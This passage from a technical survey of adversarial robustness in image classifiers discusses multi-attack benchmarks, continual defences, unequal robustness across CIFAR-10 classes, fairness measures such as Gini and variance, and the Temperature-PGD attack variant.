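| Training | Clean (%) | Hue only | All five colour and rotation changes | The same five with L∞ noise |
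|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 50.9 | 21.1 | 0.0 |
| L∞ (Madry) | 62.4 | 38.1 | 9.0 | 2.8 |
| GAT | 60.0 | 51.0 | 38.9 | 11.8 |

The L∞-trained network is less accurate than the ordinary one under colour and rotation changes, so its training may have made it more vulnerable to them. GAT helps a great deal, but its accuracy under all six changes combined is still only 11.8%. These figures aren't comparable with union or affine accuracy, because an attacker using six full budgets at once can change the image much more.

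In *CARBEN* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022), the same team introduced a leaderboard for composite attacks. Its top CIFAR-10 entry, a GAT network, had 21.70% accuracy under the composite attack with all six changes and 41.92% under AutoAttack. Another network had 66.10% under AutoAttack but 4.88% under the composite attack. Across the ten best L∞ networks on RobustBench, the rank correlation between the two tests was 0.38, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. When the composite attack left out the L∞ noise, the correlation was 0.16.

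Hsiung and colleagues conclude that rankings based on norms alone are biased and incomplete. The individual scores support this better than the correlations do. With only ten networks, a correlation of 0.38 could easily be due to chance, and the networks were chosen for their high AutoAttack scores, so they differ little on that test. GAT also has an advantage because its training used the same kinds of change as the test. Dai and colleagues also object that CARBEN's colour and rotation changes apply to the whole image and are much weaker than attacks that adjust each pixel's colour or position separately.

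### Nine attack types at 20 strengths

Dai and colleagues' own benchmark, MultiRobustBench, tests each network against nine attack types at 20 strengths, or 180 attacks. The original evaluation covered 16 CIFAR-10 networks, none of which had trained on all nine types. Besides the L∞, L2 and L1 norms, the types are:

- StAdv, which shifts each pixel by a small distance and keeps neighbouring shifts similar.
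- Elastic attacks, a related method that smooths the shifts with a blur.
- ReColor, which replaces each colour with a nearby one.
- L1 and L∞ JPEG attacks, which change the numbers that encode the image in JPEG compression.
- LPIPS attacks, which limit how far the image moves in the internal features of another neural network, a distance that matches human perception better than the norms do.

Some of these attacks are harder to resist than others, so the benchmark compares each network with a specialist. The competitiveness ratio for a network h and an attack P is:

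$$\text{CR}(h, P) = 100 \times \frac{\text{accuracy of } h \text{ under } P}{\text{best achievable accuracy under } P}$$

Nobody knows the best achievable accuracy, so Dai and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on each attack and used their average accuracy over three runs. A larger network can therefore score above 100. Here is an invented example with three attacks:

| Attack | Network's accuracy (%) | Specialist's accuracy (%) | Competitiveness ratio |
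|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 60 | 75 | 80 |
| ReColor | 45 | 60 | 75 |
| Elastic | 2 | 50 | 4 |

The average ratio is 53 and the worst is 4. MultiRobustBench has a separate leaderboard for each.

Like worst single-attack accuracy, the worst ratio is taken over attacks, not as a per-image union. In the example, if the 2% of images that withstand the elastic attack all fail under ReColor, union accuracy is zero, but the worst ratio is still 4. Dai and colleagues avoided the union because one extremely strong attack that even a specialist can't resist would dominate it. Dividing by the specialist's accuracy corrects for this, but the result is no longer the share of images that withstand every attack.

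The stability constant measures how sharply accuracy changes between attacks of similar difficulty. The difficulty s of an attack is the specialist's error rate. The calculation compares each attack P₁ covered by the network's training with every other attack P₂ whose difficulty is within three points, and keeps the largest ratio:

$$L = \max_{P_1, P_2} \frac{|\text{acc}(P_1) - \text{acc}(P_2)|}{|s(P_1) - s(P_2)|}$$

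Suppose specialists have error rates of 25% on an L2 attack and 27% on a StAdv attack, a gap of 2 points. A network trained on L2 has accuracies of 60% and 10% on the same attacks, a gap of 50 points. Its ratio for this pair is 50/2, or 25, where lower is better.

The published constants for adversarially trained networks are far higher, from about 458 to 5,823. Accuracies can't differ by more than 100 points, so a constant of 5,000 means that the two difficulties differed by at most 0.02 points. Retraining the specialists could easily change such a small difference, and the constant with it, so the exact values don't mean much.

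### Worse than guessing

The best average competitiveness ratio was 67.76, for a network trained on all three norms with extra data. The best worst-case ratio was 3.30, for one trained on LPIPS attacks. Because a specialist's accuracy can't exceed 100%, each of the 16 networks was at most 3.3% accurate under at least one attack. Random guessing would be about 10% accurate under any attack.

The networks were weakest against attacks that move pixels. Elastic and StAdv attacks had the lowest average ratios across the 16 networks. No network averaged above 38.48 over the elastic attacks or 50.35 over the StAdv attacks.

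The worst case includes some very strong attacks, though, with L2 budgets up to 2.5, five times the usual one, and L∞ budgets up to about three times 8/255. The low scores therefore don't show that every network is worse than guessing at ordinary budgets. But the specialists, small networks each trained on the attack they were tested against, faced the same strengths, and a ratio near 3 means that the specialist did about 30 times better.

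The usual ways to improve robustness didn't solve the problem. In further experiments with LPIPS training, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 generally had higher ratios than the larger ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. Adding a million synthetic training images raised the average ratio to 69.14 but hardly changed the worst ratio. Longer training raised the average but lowered the worst ratio, because the networks became more vulnerable to elastic attacks.

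The MultiRobustBench website still describes the same nine attack types and 20 strengths, and still covers only CIFAR-10.

### Training for attacks nobody has listed

Papers often call attacks "unseen" when they only use a different norm, which is a fairly mild test. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) trains on L∞ attacks, then also tests on L1 attacks, L2 attacks and common image corruptions. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) covers purification, which uses a generative model to clean each image before classification. One such defence, ADBM, was tuned only on L∞ attacks but had 49.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under L1 attacks and 63.3% under L2 attacks. MultiRobustBench excludes networks with random steps, which are common in purification, because its attacks might overestimate their robustness. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) covers attacks of unknown strength,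 not unknown type.

In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) included attacks that move pixels or change colours. They added a penalty to adversarial training based on how far an attack on a training image can move the network's class scores. They proved that the difference in loss between two attacks is limited by how far each can move the scores, plus a term for sampling error. Training reduces this distance only for the known attack, so the proof does not guarantee robustness to a new one.

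In practice, the penalty helped considerably. The table shows two CIFAR-10 networks trained only on L2 attacks.

| Training | Clean (%) | L2 | StAdv | L∞ | ReColor | Union of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 only | 91.17 | 69.70 | 2.08 | 28.41 | 44.94 | 1.24 |
| L2 with penalty | 89.43 | 69.84 | 48.23 | 34.00 | 65.46 | 31.27 |

Clean accuracy fell by 1.7 points, and training took about twice as long. The StAdv and ReColor tests each used a single gradient-based attack with 20 steps, so gradient masking could account for part of the gain.

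Union accuracy is much lower over a longer list of attacks. Dai and colleagues also tested networks trained on L2 or L∞ attacks, with several kinds of penalty, against 12 attack types, including artificial snow and kaleidoscope patterns. Union accuracy ranged from 0.10% without a penalty to 8.36% with the best one. A union accuracy of 31% over four types therefore doesn't reliably predict how a network would do against a fifth.

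### Updating a network when a new attack appears

*Position: Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) argues that researchers should stop treating a network as fixed once it is in use and design defences that developers can update quickly. The simplified version of this goal, continual adaptive robustness, sets a looser limit on the loss for a short grace period after a new attack appears, and a stricter limit after that.

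Fine-tuning the network on a new attack makes it less robust to the old ones. When Dai and colleagues fine-tuned their L2-trained network on StAdv alone, its accuracy against L2 attacks fell from 69.7% to 45.5%. When they used the penalty in both initial training and fine-tuning, it fell only from 69.8% to 62.2%.

The best final network also kept training on the old attacks, with high-loss attacks chosen more often. After updates for StAdv, L∞ and ReColor, it reached a union accuracy of 34.92% in a total of 26.9 hours. Max training on all four types from scratch reached 37.44% in 61.1 hours. The case for updating is stronger than those totals suggest, because each update took only about three hours. But training from scratch had a clearer advantage on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

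In some work on continual defence, "new attack" means a new algorithm. Wang, Wang and Qian (2025), in *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training*, trained a network on a sequence that began with FGSM, BIM and PGD, which usually search the same L∞ set. Their network had 60.71% accuracy on ImageNet under FGSM and 62.83% under PGD. All six rival methods were also more accurate under PGD, although a properly run PGD attack should reduce accuracy more than FGSM does. These results provide little evidence of how well the defence would work against a new perturbation type.

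Even when developers know about a new attack type, training on it can conflict with what the network has already learned. In *TaFD*, Xie, He and Fang (2026) studied L∞ noise and ACE, an attack that shifts colours across the whole image. They argue that the conflict arises because a network that ignores colour shifts must rely more on other image features to tell classes apart, which makes it more sensitive to noise.

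| Method, on CIFAR-100 | Accuracy under L∞ attack (%) | Accuracy under ACE (%) | Highest possible union (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAMP | 25.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| MNG | 4.7 | 30.3 | 4.7 |
| TaFD | 13.6 | 37.4 | 13.6 |

MNG combines training on several attacks with learned noise. TaFD predicts the attack type from the image's frequency pattern, then sends the image to layers specialised for that type. TaFD gives the best balance of the three, but its L∞ accuracy is about half that of a network trained on L∞ attacks alone.

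*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) reports a similar trade-off with many more attacks: 18 that change properties such as colour or shape, plus several norm attacks. Giving the norm attacks more weight in training improved robustness to them but reduced robustness to the others. The paper lists mixtures of perturbation types as future work.

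## Which classes fail under attack?

On CIFAR-10, the classes that fail under attack are mostly animals, and cats fail most often. A network trained to resist attacks may correctly label two thirds of the automobiles under attack but only one sixth of the cats, a difference that an average over the ten classes doesn't show.

### The first findings

Several teams noticed this independently in 2020 and 2021. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained two copies of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, one normally and one on PGD examples with an L∞ budget of 8/255. They then attacked both with 20 steps of PGD. For the adversarially trained network, they reported 93% clean and 67% robust accuracy on automobiles, but 65% and 17% on cats. The accuracies in the table are converted from the error rates in their appendix, which differ slightly from these figures.

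| Class | Ordinary training, clean (%) | Adversarial training, clean (%) | Adversarial training, under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 98.2 | 93.9 | 65.7 |
| Ship | 96.5 | 93.6 | 59.2 |
| Truck | 95.7 | 90.5 | 57.7 |
| Airplane | 96.0 | 88.3 | 55.1 |
| Horse | 94.8 | 90.2 | 53.0 |
| Frog | 94.9 | 87.4 | 48.5 |
| Dog | 90.0 | 73.1 | 33.6 |
| Bird | 93.6 | 76.7 | 31.6 |
| Deer | 93.9 | 79.2 | 25.3 |
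| Cat | 88.7 | 65.2 | 17.3 |
| **Mean** | **94.2** | **83.8** | **44.7** |

The table has no PGD column for the ordinary network because its accuracy under PGD was zero in every class. Adversarial training therefore helped all ten classes under attack, but the gain in robust accuracy and the loss of clean accuracy varied widely by class. Automobiles gained 65.7 points of robust accuracy and lost 4.3 points of clean accuracy, while cats gained 17.3 and lost 23.5.

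Low clean accuracy only partly explains the network's errors on cats under attack. Among images that the network labels correctly before the attack, 70% of automobiles stay correct under PGD, compared with only 27% of cats.

With a larger network, a wide ResNet, accuracy under PGD rose by about five points for both classes, to 70.7% for automobiles and 22.8% for cats, so the gap remained. Xu and colleagues found similar differences on SVHN, a dataset of digits from photographs of house numbers, with robust accuracy of 61.2% for the digit 1 and 26.3% for the digit 8. The pattern also appeared with L2 training and with randomized smoothing, a certified defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote.

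Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, tested how much the result depends on the setup. They wrote down their plan before running the main experiments, which makes it harder to report only the favourable ones. The plan covered six image datasets, several families of networks, and different training settings, and they found unequal class accuracy throughout. In one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, average accuracy under attack was 48.8%, and accuracy on cats, again the weakest class, was more than 30 points lower.

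Benz and colleagues find a smaller disparity in ordinary networks too, whereas Xu and colleagues describe it as absent, or at least negligible, in those networks. The table above supports Benz and colleagues, since cats and dogs were already the two weakest classes before any adversarial training.

*Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, a 2025 paper on training methods, found that cats and deer were still the most vulnerable CIFAR-10 classes under 100-step PGD.

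### Four measures of inequality

Write aₖ for the accuracy on class k, K for the number of classes and ā for the mean of the class accuracies. Four measures are common:

$$\text{worst class} = \min_k a_k \qquad\qquad \text{class gap} = \max_k a_k - \min_k a_k$$

$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}(a_k-\bar a)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{Gini} = \frac{\sum_i\sum_j |a_i-a_j|}{2K^2\,\bar a}$$

Take the PGD column from the table. Worst-class accuracy is 17.3%, for cats, and the class gap is 65.7 − 17.3 = 48.4 points.

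The variance is the average squared distance of the class accuracies from their mean. Accuracy on cats is 27.4 points below the mean, so cats contribute 27.4², or 751. The average over all ten classes is 243, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 15.6 points. Some papers write accuracies as fractions instead of percentages, which turns a variance of 243 into 0.0243.

The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, is 0.195 across the classes, where 0 means that all classes are equal. It is half the average difference between two classes, divided by the mean of 44.7. The average difference is 17.4 points over all 100 pairs, including each class paired with itself.

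| Network and test | Mean (%) | Worst class (%) | Class gap | Variance | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, clean | 94.2 | 88.7 | 9.5 | 7.6 | 0.016 |
| Adversarial training, clean | 83.8 | 65.2 | 28.7 | 84.9 | 0.060 |
| Adversarial training, under PGD | 44.7 | 17.3 | 48.4 | 243 | 0.195 |
| Ordinary training, under PGD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Undefined |

Measures of equality can be misleading, as the last row shows. A network that fails on every image has no class gap and no variance, so it counts as perfectly fair by both measures. Of the four measures, only worst-class accuracy shows the failure.

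The measures also react differently to a change of scale. If every class accuracy fell by half, the class gap would halve and the variance would drop to a quarter, but the Gini coefficient would stay the same. The standard deviation divided by the mean, here 0.35, would also stay the same. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) reports this ratio alongside worst-class accuracy.

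Relative measures of inequality between classes depend on whether they are calculated from accuracy or error rates. With error rates, the Gini coefficient is 0.257 for the ordinary network on clean images and 0.158 for the adversarially trained one under PGD, so the ordinary network appears more unequal. With accuracy, the order is reversed. The ordinary network makes six times as many mistakes on cats as on automobiles (11.3% against 1.8%), while the ratio for the adversarially trained network under attack is only 2.4. The class gap and the variance are the same whether calculated from accuracy or error rates.

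When a dataset has many classes, accuracy on the single worst class is an unreliable measure. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, and the lowest class accuracy is often close to zero. The soft-label paper therefore reports accuracy on the worst 10% of CIFAR-100 classes.

High accuracy on a class can also be misleading, because a classifier that labels every image "frog" gets every frog right. Benz and colleagues saw a mild form of this when they added random noise to CIFAR-10 images. One class had strikingly high accuracy because the network also assigned many images from other classes to it.

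### How much does adversarial training add?

*Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (Tian, Kuang and colleagues, 2021) reports the variance and the class gap on six image datasets. One of these, STL-10, has the same classes as CIFAR-10, except that monkeys replace frogs. The ordinary-training figures are for clean images, and the adversarial-training figures are for images attacked with PGD. The last column is calculated from the two variances.

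| Collection | Class gap, ordinary | Class gap, adversarial | Variance, ordinary | Variance, adversarial | Variance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.0 | 6.0 | 0.11 | 2.71 | 25 |
| SVHN | 5.5 | 37.1 | 2.78 | 110 | 40 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.8 | 52.8 | 10.75 | 284 | 26 |
| STL-10 | 36.1 | 51.0 | 152 | 250 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.0 | 44.0 | 116 | 213 | 1.8 |
| ImageNet | 68.0 | 78.0 | 502 | 637 | 1.3 |

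Even on MNIST, where the network labelled more than 95% of the digits correctly under attack, accuracy was six points lower on the weakest digit than on the strongest. On ImageNet the gap between classes was close to 80 points. For the two datasets with the most classes, Tian and colleagues plotted 12 classes chosen at random. If the gaps in the table cover only those 12, the gaps over all classes are at least as large.

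Tian and colleagues emphasise that the variance on CIFAR-10 is 28 times as high with adversarial training as with ordinary training, although their own table gives a ratio of 26. CIFAR-10 isn't typical, however. On ImageNet the variance rose by only about a quarter, because the ordinary network already performed very unequally across classes. The datasets probably differ because ordinary networks label nearly all MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 images correctly, which leaves little room for differences between classes, while on harder datasets the differences are visible before any attack.

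The comparison also changes both the training and the test. We can roughly separate their effects using the figures from Xu and colleagues. On clean images, adversarial training raised the variance from 7.6 to 84.9, a factor of 11. Attacking the adversarially trained network raised it from 84.9 to 243, a factor of about 3. In absolute terms, about a third of the total increase came from the training and the rest from the attack.

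### GF-Score

Attacking every image in a test set is slow, and Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, offer a way to compare classes without running any attack. They build on a measure that Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, designed for whole networks. For each image, it uses the margin between the probability of the correct class and that of the most likely wrong class:

$$g(x) = \sqrt{\pi/2}\;\cdot\;\max\big(0,\; p_{\text{correct}} - p_{\text{best wrong}}\big)$$

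If a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.7 and the next class 0.3, the margin is 0.4 and the score is 1.25 × 0.4, or 0.50. A misclassified image scores zero. Li and colleagues average the scores over images from a generative model, which stands in for the unknown population of real images. Shah and colleagues average the scores separately for each class, then report the range and Gini coefficient of the class averages, along with the lowest average.

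The scores cover 22 robust networks from RobustBench. Among the 17 CIFAR-10 networks, cats had the lowest score in 13 and dogs in the other four, while automobiles had the highest score in ten of the 17. Two of the five ImageNet networks had a score of 0.000 on at least one class, and the lowest class score in each of the other three was between 0.003 and 0.009.

Li and colleagues point out that their score measures a margin, while AutoAttack measures accuracy under attack at a fixed budget. The two measures can disagree widely. In their CIFAR-10 results, one network with 74.50% accuracy under attack has a score of 0.124, while another with 72.91% has a score of 0.569.

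The same caution applies to the zeros on ImageNet. A class score rounds to zero only if, before any attack, the network mislabels nearly every image of the class or labels it correctly by only a tiny margin, so those two networks hardly recognise the class.

Both papers call the score certified, meaning that no L2 perturbation smaller than g(x) can change the label. This can't hold for every network. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by 100, as in the earlier example about cross-entropy, pushes g(x) towards 1.25 on correctly labelled images without making the network any harder to fool. Shah and colleagues rescale class scores this way as a calibration step, which raised one ImageNet network's overall score from 0.545 to 0.800 without changing any labels. Li and colleagues checked 20 images on one CIFAR-10 network and found no successful perturbation smaller than the score, but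 this supports the bound only for that network.

The score takes little compute and is better understood as an indicator of the classes for which a network's predictions are uncertain. On CIFAR-10, it identifies the same weak classes as real attacks.

### Are more robust networks more unequal?

Shah and colleagues conclude that networks with a higher overall score are more uneven across classes, because those networks had a wider range between their strongest and weakest classes. Their CIFAR-10 table supports this only when unevenness is measured by that range. The rank correlations below are calculated from the table's 17 networks, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

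| Measure across classes | Correlation with overall score | Correlation with accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Gini coefficient | −0.81 | −0.67 |

As the overall score rises, the range of class scores grows, but their Gini coefficient tends to fall. The weakest class's score also rises, and its correlation with the overall score is 0.93. Among the five ImageNet networks, those with higher overall scores likewise have wider ranges but lower Gini coefficients.

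Two of the CIFAR-10 networks show how this happens. RobustBench lists them as Wu2020 and Augustin2020.

| | Wu2020 | Augustin2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under L2 attack (%) | 73.66 | 72.91 |
| Overall score | 0.105 | 0.488 |
| Weakest class | 0.047 (dog) | 0.218 (cat) |
| Strongest class | 0.158 (horse and truck) | 0.652 (automobile) |
| Range | 0.111 | 0.435 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.194 | 0.142 |

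Judged by the range of its class scores, Wu2020 is the fairest of the 17 and Augustin2020 the least fair. But Augustin2020's weakest class scores higher than Wu2020's strongest. The two are almost equally accurate under attack, so the fourfold difference in scores mostly reflects how confident their predictions are. Multiplying every class score by four also multiplies the range by four, but the ratios between classes stay the same.

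Shah and colleagues also propose a fairness-adjusted score, which is the mean class score minus half the range of class scores. This score can fall even when a class improves and none gets worse. If the strongest of ten classes gains 0.10 and the others don't change, the mean rises by 0.01 but the penalty rises by 0.05, so the adjusted score falls by 0.04.

An experiment that varied only the strength of adversarial training provides better evidence. Ma, Wang and Liu (2022), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with L∞ budgets from 4/255 to 16/255 and tested them at 16/255 and above, at least twice the usual budget. These are their results for a ResNet-50 under FGSM at 16/255.

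| Training budget | Mean (%) | Cat (%) | Deer (%) | Horse (%) | Ship (%) | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 28.9 | 12.0 | 17.5 | 39.9 | 34.2 | 124 |
| 8/255 | 37.7 | 10.9 | 16.7 | 49.6 | 53.5 | 236 |
| 16/255 | 41.3 | 7.8 | 13.7 | 51.4 | 62.4 | 389 |

Here the weak classes lost accuracy while the average rose by 12 points, which is a real trade-off whichever measure is used. But FGSM is the weakest of the attacks that Ma and colleagues used. Under 20-step PGD, mean accuracy rose from 3.3% to 23.9% and the variance between classes rose from 7 to 154. Relative to the mean, the standard deviation fell from about 0.8 times to about 0.5 times. When a network misclassifies almost every image, the class accuracies can't be far apart, so some growth in the variance is inevitable as the network improves.

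Stronger training can widen the absolute gap between classes, and in at least one test it worsened results for the weakest class. But results from the published networks do not support the broader claim that greater robustness generally harms the weakest class.

### When does a weak class matter?

Under PGD, the network trained by Xu and colleagues mislabels 55% of a balanced set of images but 83% of the cats. The overall rate applies to an attacker who cannot choose the image, so it understates the risk from one who needs only a single wrong label and can choose to attack a cat.

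Other attackers cannot choose the class and care about only one. A person who wants a car to misread a particular stop sign gains nothing from errors on speed limits. Xu and colleagues use a similar example, a traffic-sign recogniser that performs well overall but is fragile for a few signs, and Benz and colleagues worry about pedestrians. Neither team tested a driving system, where errors can do far more harm than mistaking a cat for a dog, but an overall figure can hide a weak class there too. If pedestrians made up 1% of the images and had a robust accuracy of 20%, while everything else had 60%, the overall figure would be 59.6%. Tripling the accuracy on pedestrians would raise it by only 0.4 points, which most leaderboard readers would ignore.

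Equal accuracy is also the wrong goal in such a case, because errors on pedestrians do far more harm than errors on parked cars. An evaluator can instead set a minimum accuracy for each class based on how much harm a mistake would do. The class accuracies in this section also measure only how often an attacker can move an image out of its true class. An attacker who wants to be accepted as someone else, for example by a face-recognition lock, needs a particular wrong label. To measure how often such attacks succeed, the evaluator has to record which label each attacked image received.

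The same breakdown works for groups that aren't classes. Li and colleagues scored six online services that guess a person's gender from a photograph, using generated faces. All six had lower scores for faces with glasses than for faces without, a difference that a table split only into "male" and "female" would have missed. When they checked this on one service with Square Attack, accuracy was 65.8% with glasses and 89.0% without.

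## What does a table of attacks by classes show?

An attack-by-class table shows whether the same classes are weak against different attacks. It can also show that an attack failed on some classes and made them look more robust than they are.

### Four defences, five attacks

Tian and colleagues published a detailed example for CIFAR-10. They trained a wide ResNet with each of four defences:

- Madry's PGD training.
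- TRADES.
- MART, which pays extra attention to training images that the network gets wrong.
- HE (hypersphere embedding), which fixes the length of the features and weights in the last layer.

They then ran five attacks on each network, all with an L∞ budget of 0.031, so the rows compare attack algorithms and not perturbation types. Besides FGSM and 20-step PGD, they used:

- The Carlini–Wagner attack (CW), which follows gradients but works on the gap between class scores instead of cross-entropy.
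- N attack, which sees only the network's outputs and learns from batches of 300 random variations which changes do damage.
- A transfer attack, which runs PGD on an ordinary network and shows the resulting images to the robust one.

These are the accuracies, in per cent, of the network with Madry's training. The classes run from weakest to strongest under PGD:

| Attack | Cat | Deer | Dog | Bird | Frog | Horse | Ship | Airplane | Truck | Automobile | All |
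|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | 68.3 | 78.9 | 69.2 | 71.0 | 86.3 | 82.9 | 87.6 | 84.5 | 86.4 | 87.7 | 80.2 |
| FGSM | 41.5 | 54.2 | 49.4 | 51.9 | 73.9 | 72.5 | 78.5 | 73.7 | 78.5 | 81.2 | 65.5 |
| CW | 37.7 | 41.5 | 41.0 | 43.0 | 57.5 | 60.0 | 71.5 | 67.5 | 72.0 | 79.5 | 57.1 |
| N attack | 31.4 | 42.7 | 49.0 | 43.7 | 53.7 | 60.1 | 64.4 | 67.5 | 71.1 | 77.7 | 56.1 |
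| PGD | 25.3 | 36.7 | 38.6 | 39.1 | 57.4 | 59.5 | 63.1 | 63.8 | 66.8 | 71.6 | 52.1 |

The transfer attack reduces accuracy very little. The TRADES network correctly labels 71.0% of unaltered cat images and 68.0% under the transfer attack, so this row is a rough estimate of clean accuracy.

PGD is the strongest attack overall, but N attack is stronger on frogs, lowering accuracy to 53.7%. On each of the other three networks, CW was also stronger than PGD on frogs. However, Tian and colleagues ran CW and N attack on only about 200 images per class, and the frog images in that sample may have been harder than average.

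### Which classes do the attacks agree on?

Cats have the lowest accuracy and automobiles the highest in all 20 combinations of defence and attack. The attacks disagree about which class comes second from the bottom:

| Defence | Transfer | FGSM | CW | N attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry | Dog | Dog | Dog | Deer | Deer |
| TRADES | Dog | Bird | Bird | Bird | Bird |
| MART | Dog | Deer | Deer and dog | Deer | Deer |
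| HE | Bird | Bird | Bird | Bird | Bird |

The answer depends more on the defence than on the attack. Some margins are tiny, such as the half a point between dogs and deer on Madry's network under CW, which is one image in 200. It's therefore safer to treat birds, deer and dogs as a group, weaker than the other six classes but stronger than cats. This holds in 19 of the 20 rows. The exception is the TRADES network under N attack, where frogs do worse than dogs.

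### Do stronger attacks mainly hurt the weak classes?

Tian and colleagues say that they do. They argue that stronger attacks improve on weaker ones mainly by breaking more images from the vulnerable classes, which they define as those below the network's overall accuracy. In their CIFAR-10 table these are nearly always birds, cats, deer and dogs. The falls from FGSM to PGD on Madry's network give only partial support:

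| Class | FGSM (%) | PGD (%) | Fall in points | Fall as a share of FGSM accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | 54.2 | 36.7 | 17.5 | 32% |
| Frog | 73.9 | 57.4 | 16.5 | 22% |
| Cat | 41.5 | 25.3 | 16.2 | 39% |
| Ship | 78.5 | 63.1 | 15.4 | 20% |
| Horse | 72.5 | 59.5 | 13.0 | 18% |
| Bird | 51.9 | 39.1 | 12.8 | 25% |
| Truck | 78.5 | 66.8 | 11.7 | 15% |
| Dog | 49.4 | 38.6 | 10.8 | 22% |
| Airplane | 73.7 | 63.8 | 9.9 | 13% |
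| Automobile | 81.2 | 71.6 | 9.6 | 12% |
| **All** | **65.5** | **52.1** | **13.4** | **20%** |

Deer and cats lost a lot of accuracy, but so did frogs and ships, which are strong classes. Dogs lost less than the average. The four weak classes make up 40% of the images and account for 43% of the additional errors. For the other three defences, that share is between 44% and 46%. So the stronger attack affects weak classes slightly more, but more than half of the additional errors come from the strong classes.

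Tian and colleagues make the same claim about the advantage of N attack over the transfer attack. In that comparison, the weak classes account for 43% to 50% of the additional errors, and the frog class has the largest fall on two of the four networks.

The claim looks much better in relative terms. Cats lost 39% of the accuracy they had under FGSM and automobiles 12%, so a cat image that withstood FGSM was about three times as likely as an automobile image to fail under PGD. But the order reverses if the change is measured relative to the number of errors, which rose by 28% for cats, 51% for automobiles and 72% for ships. The share of accuracy lost is the better measure of how easily a stronger attack breaks images that withstood a weaker one.

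Later results are similar. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* reports the average and worst-class accuracy of several CIFAR-10 networks under FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack. The table shows how many percentage points each accuracy fell as the attack got stronger. MobileNet-v2 is a small network designed for phones.

| Network and training | FGSM to PGD, average | FGSM to PGD, worst class | PGD to AutoAttack, average | PGD to AutoAttack, worst class |
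|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, PGD training | 7.4 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 4.9 | 6.2 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| MobileNet-v2, PGD training | 7.7 | 9.7 | 4.1 | 6.4 |
| MobileNet-v2, TRADES | 4.9 | 4.4 | 3.8 | 5.1 |

From FGSM to PGD, on two of the four networks, accuracy on the worst class fell by more percentage points than average accuracy did, and on the other two it fell by fewer. From PGD to AutoAttack, it fell by more on all four. In every case, it fell by a larger proportion than average accuracy did.

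The pattern ends when accuracy reaches zero. An ordinary ResNet-18 in the same tests had 18.6% average accuracy under FGSM and 9.0% on its worst class, but both were zero under PGD.

### Temperature-PGD

Tian and colleagues noticed that PGD often failed on images where the network spread its probability over many classes. They proposed a small change, called Temperature-PGD, which divides the class scores by a number T before computing the loss. This affects only the attacker's calculation, not the labels the network assigns.

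It works because of how the cross-entropy gradient treats the wrong classes. Write s for the class scores, y for the correct class and p for the probabilities that the attacker computes from the divided scores:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}} \qquad\qquad \nabla_x \ell = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{c \neq y} p_c\, \nabla_x (s_c - s_y)$$

The gradient pushes the image towards all nine wrong classes at once, each in proportion to its probability. L∞ PGD keeps only the sign of each component of the gradient, so its step depends on how these pushes combine, not on the gradient's overall size.

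Suppose the correct class has a score of 1, one wrong class has 0.8 and the other eight have 0. The attack should probably push towards the class with 0.8. With ordinary PGD, that class gets only 22% of the total weight, and the other eight wrong classes share the rest. Setting 1/T to 5 multiplies all the scores by five, which raises the share to 87%. With 1/T at 50, it is almost 100%.

This is the reverse of the scaling problem that Croce and Hein found, where the scores were too large and dividing them made PGD work better.

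For each defence, Tian and colleagues tried several values of 1/T up to 50 and reported the most damaging. On Madry's network, overall accuracy fell by only 0.3 points, from 52.1% to 51.8%. The HE network lost far more:

| Class | PGD (%) | Temperature-PGD, 1/T = 5 | Temperature-PGD, 1/T = 50 | Total fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | 47.9 | 43.1 | 23.0 | 24.9 |
| Cat | 34.5 | 29.4 | 17.6 | 16.9 |
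| Frog | 67.6 | 62.9 | 56.2 | 11.4 |
| Dog | 51.5 | 47.8 | 41.6 | 9.9 |
| Bird | 41.0 | 38.4 | 33.3 | 7.7 |
| Automobile | 79.3 | 74.8 | 71.8 | 7.5 |
| Truck | 73.2 | 70.8 | 65.7 | 7.5 |
| Ship | 76.9 | 74.5 | 69.9 | 7.0 |
| Airplane | 64.9 | 62.4 | 58.2 | 6.7 |
| Horse | 70.5 | 69.1 | 66.9 | 3.6 |
| **All** | **60.7** | **57.3** | **50.4** | **10.3** |

Accuracy fell by 24.9 points on deer and 3.6 on horses. Both attacks targeted the same network with the same budget and number of steps, so the first column overstates the network's robustness on deer because PGD missed some adversarial examples. This time the weak classes account for most of the additional errors (58%), and deer and cats alone account for 41%.

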